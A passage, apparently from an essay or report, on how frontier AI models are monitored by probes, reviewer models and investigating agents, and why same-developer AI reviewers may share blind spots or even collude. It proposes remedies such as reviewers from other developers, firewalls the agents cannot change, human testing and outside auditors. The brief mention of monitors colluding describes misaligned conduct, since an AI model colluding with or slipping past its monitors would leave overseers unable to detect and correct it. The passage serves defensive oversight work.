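The same worry applies to monitoring, because AI models now do much of it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews its behavior, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, all before any person responds. Reviewers built by the same company in the same way may overlook the same things, as separately written programs did in the voting experiments. They might even collude, one of the conditions in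 Dung and Mai's table.

Nuclear engineers would call this a common-cause problem with ordinary remedies. A company can use another developer's model as the reviewer, and it can add controls that contain no AI, such as a firewall that the agents have no permission to change. Probes add some diversity because they don't depend on what a model writes about itself. The federal guidance recommends testing monitors with people as well as AI systems, and bringing in outside auditors. People are the layer least likely to share a model's flaws, although people investigated the June alert and let the test continue.
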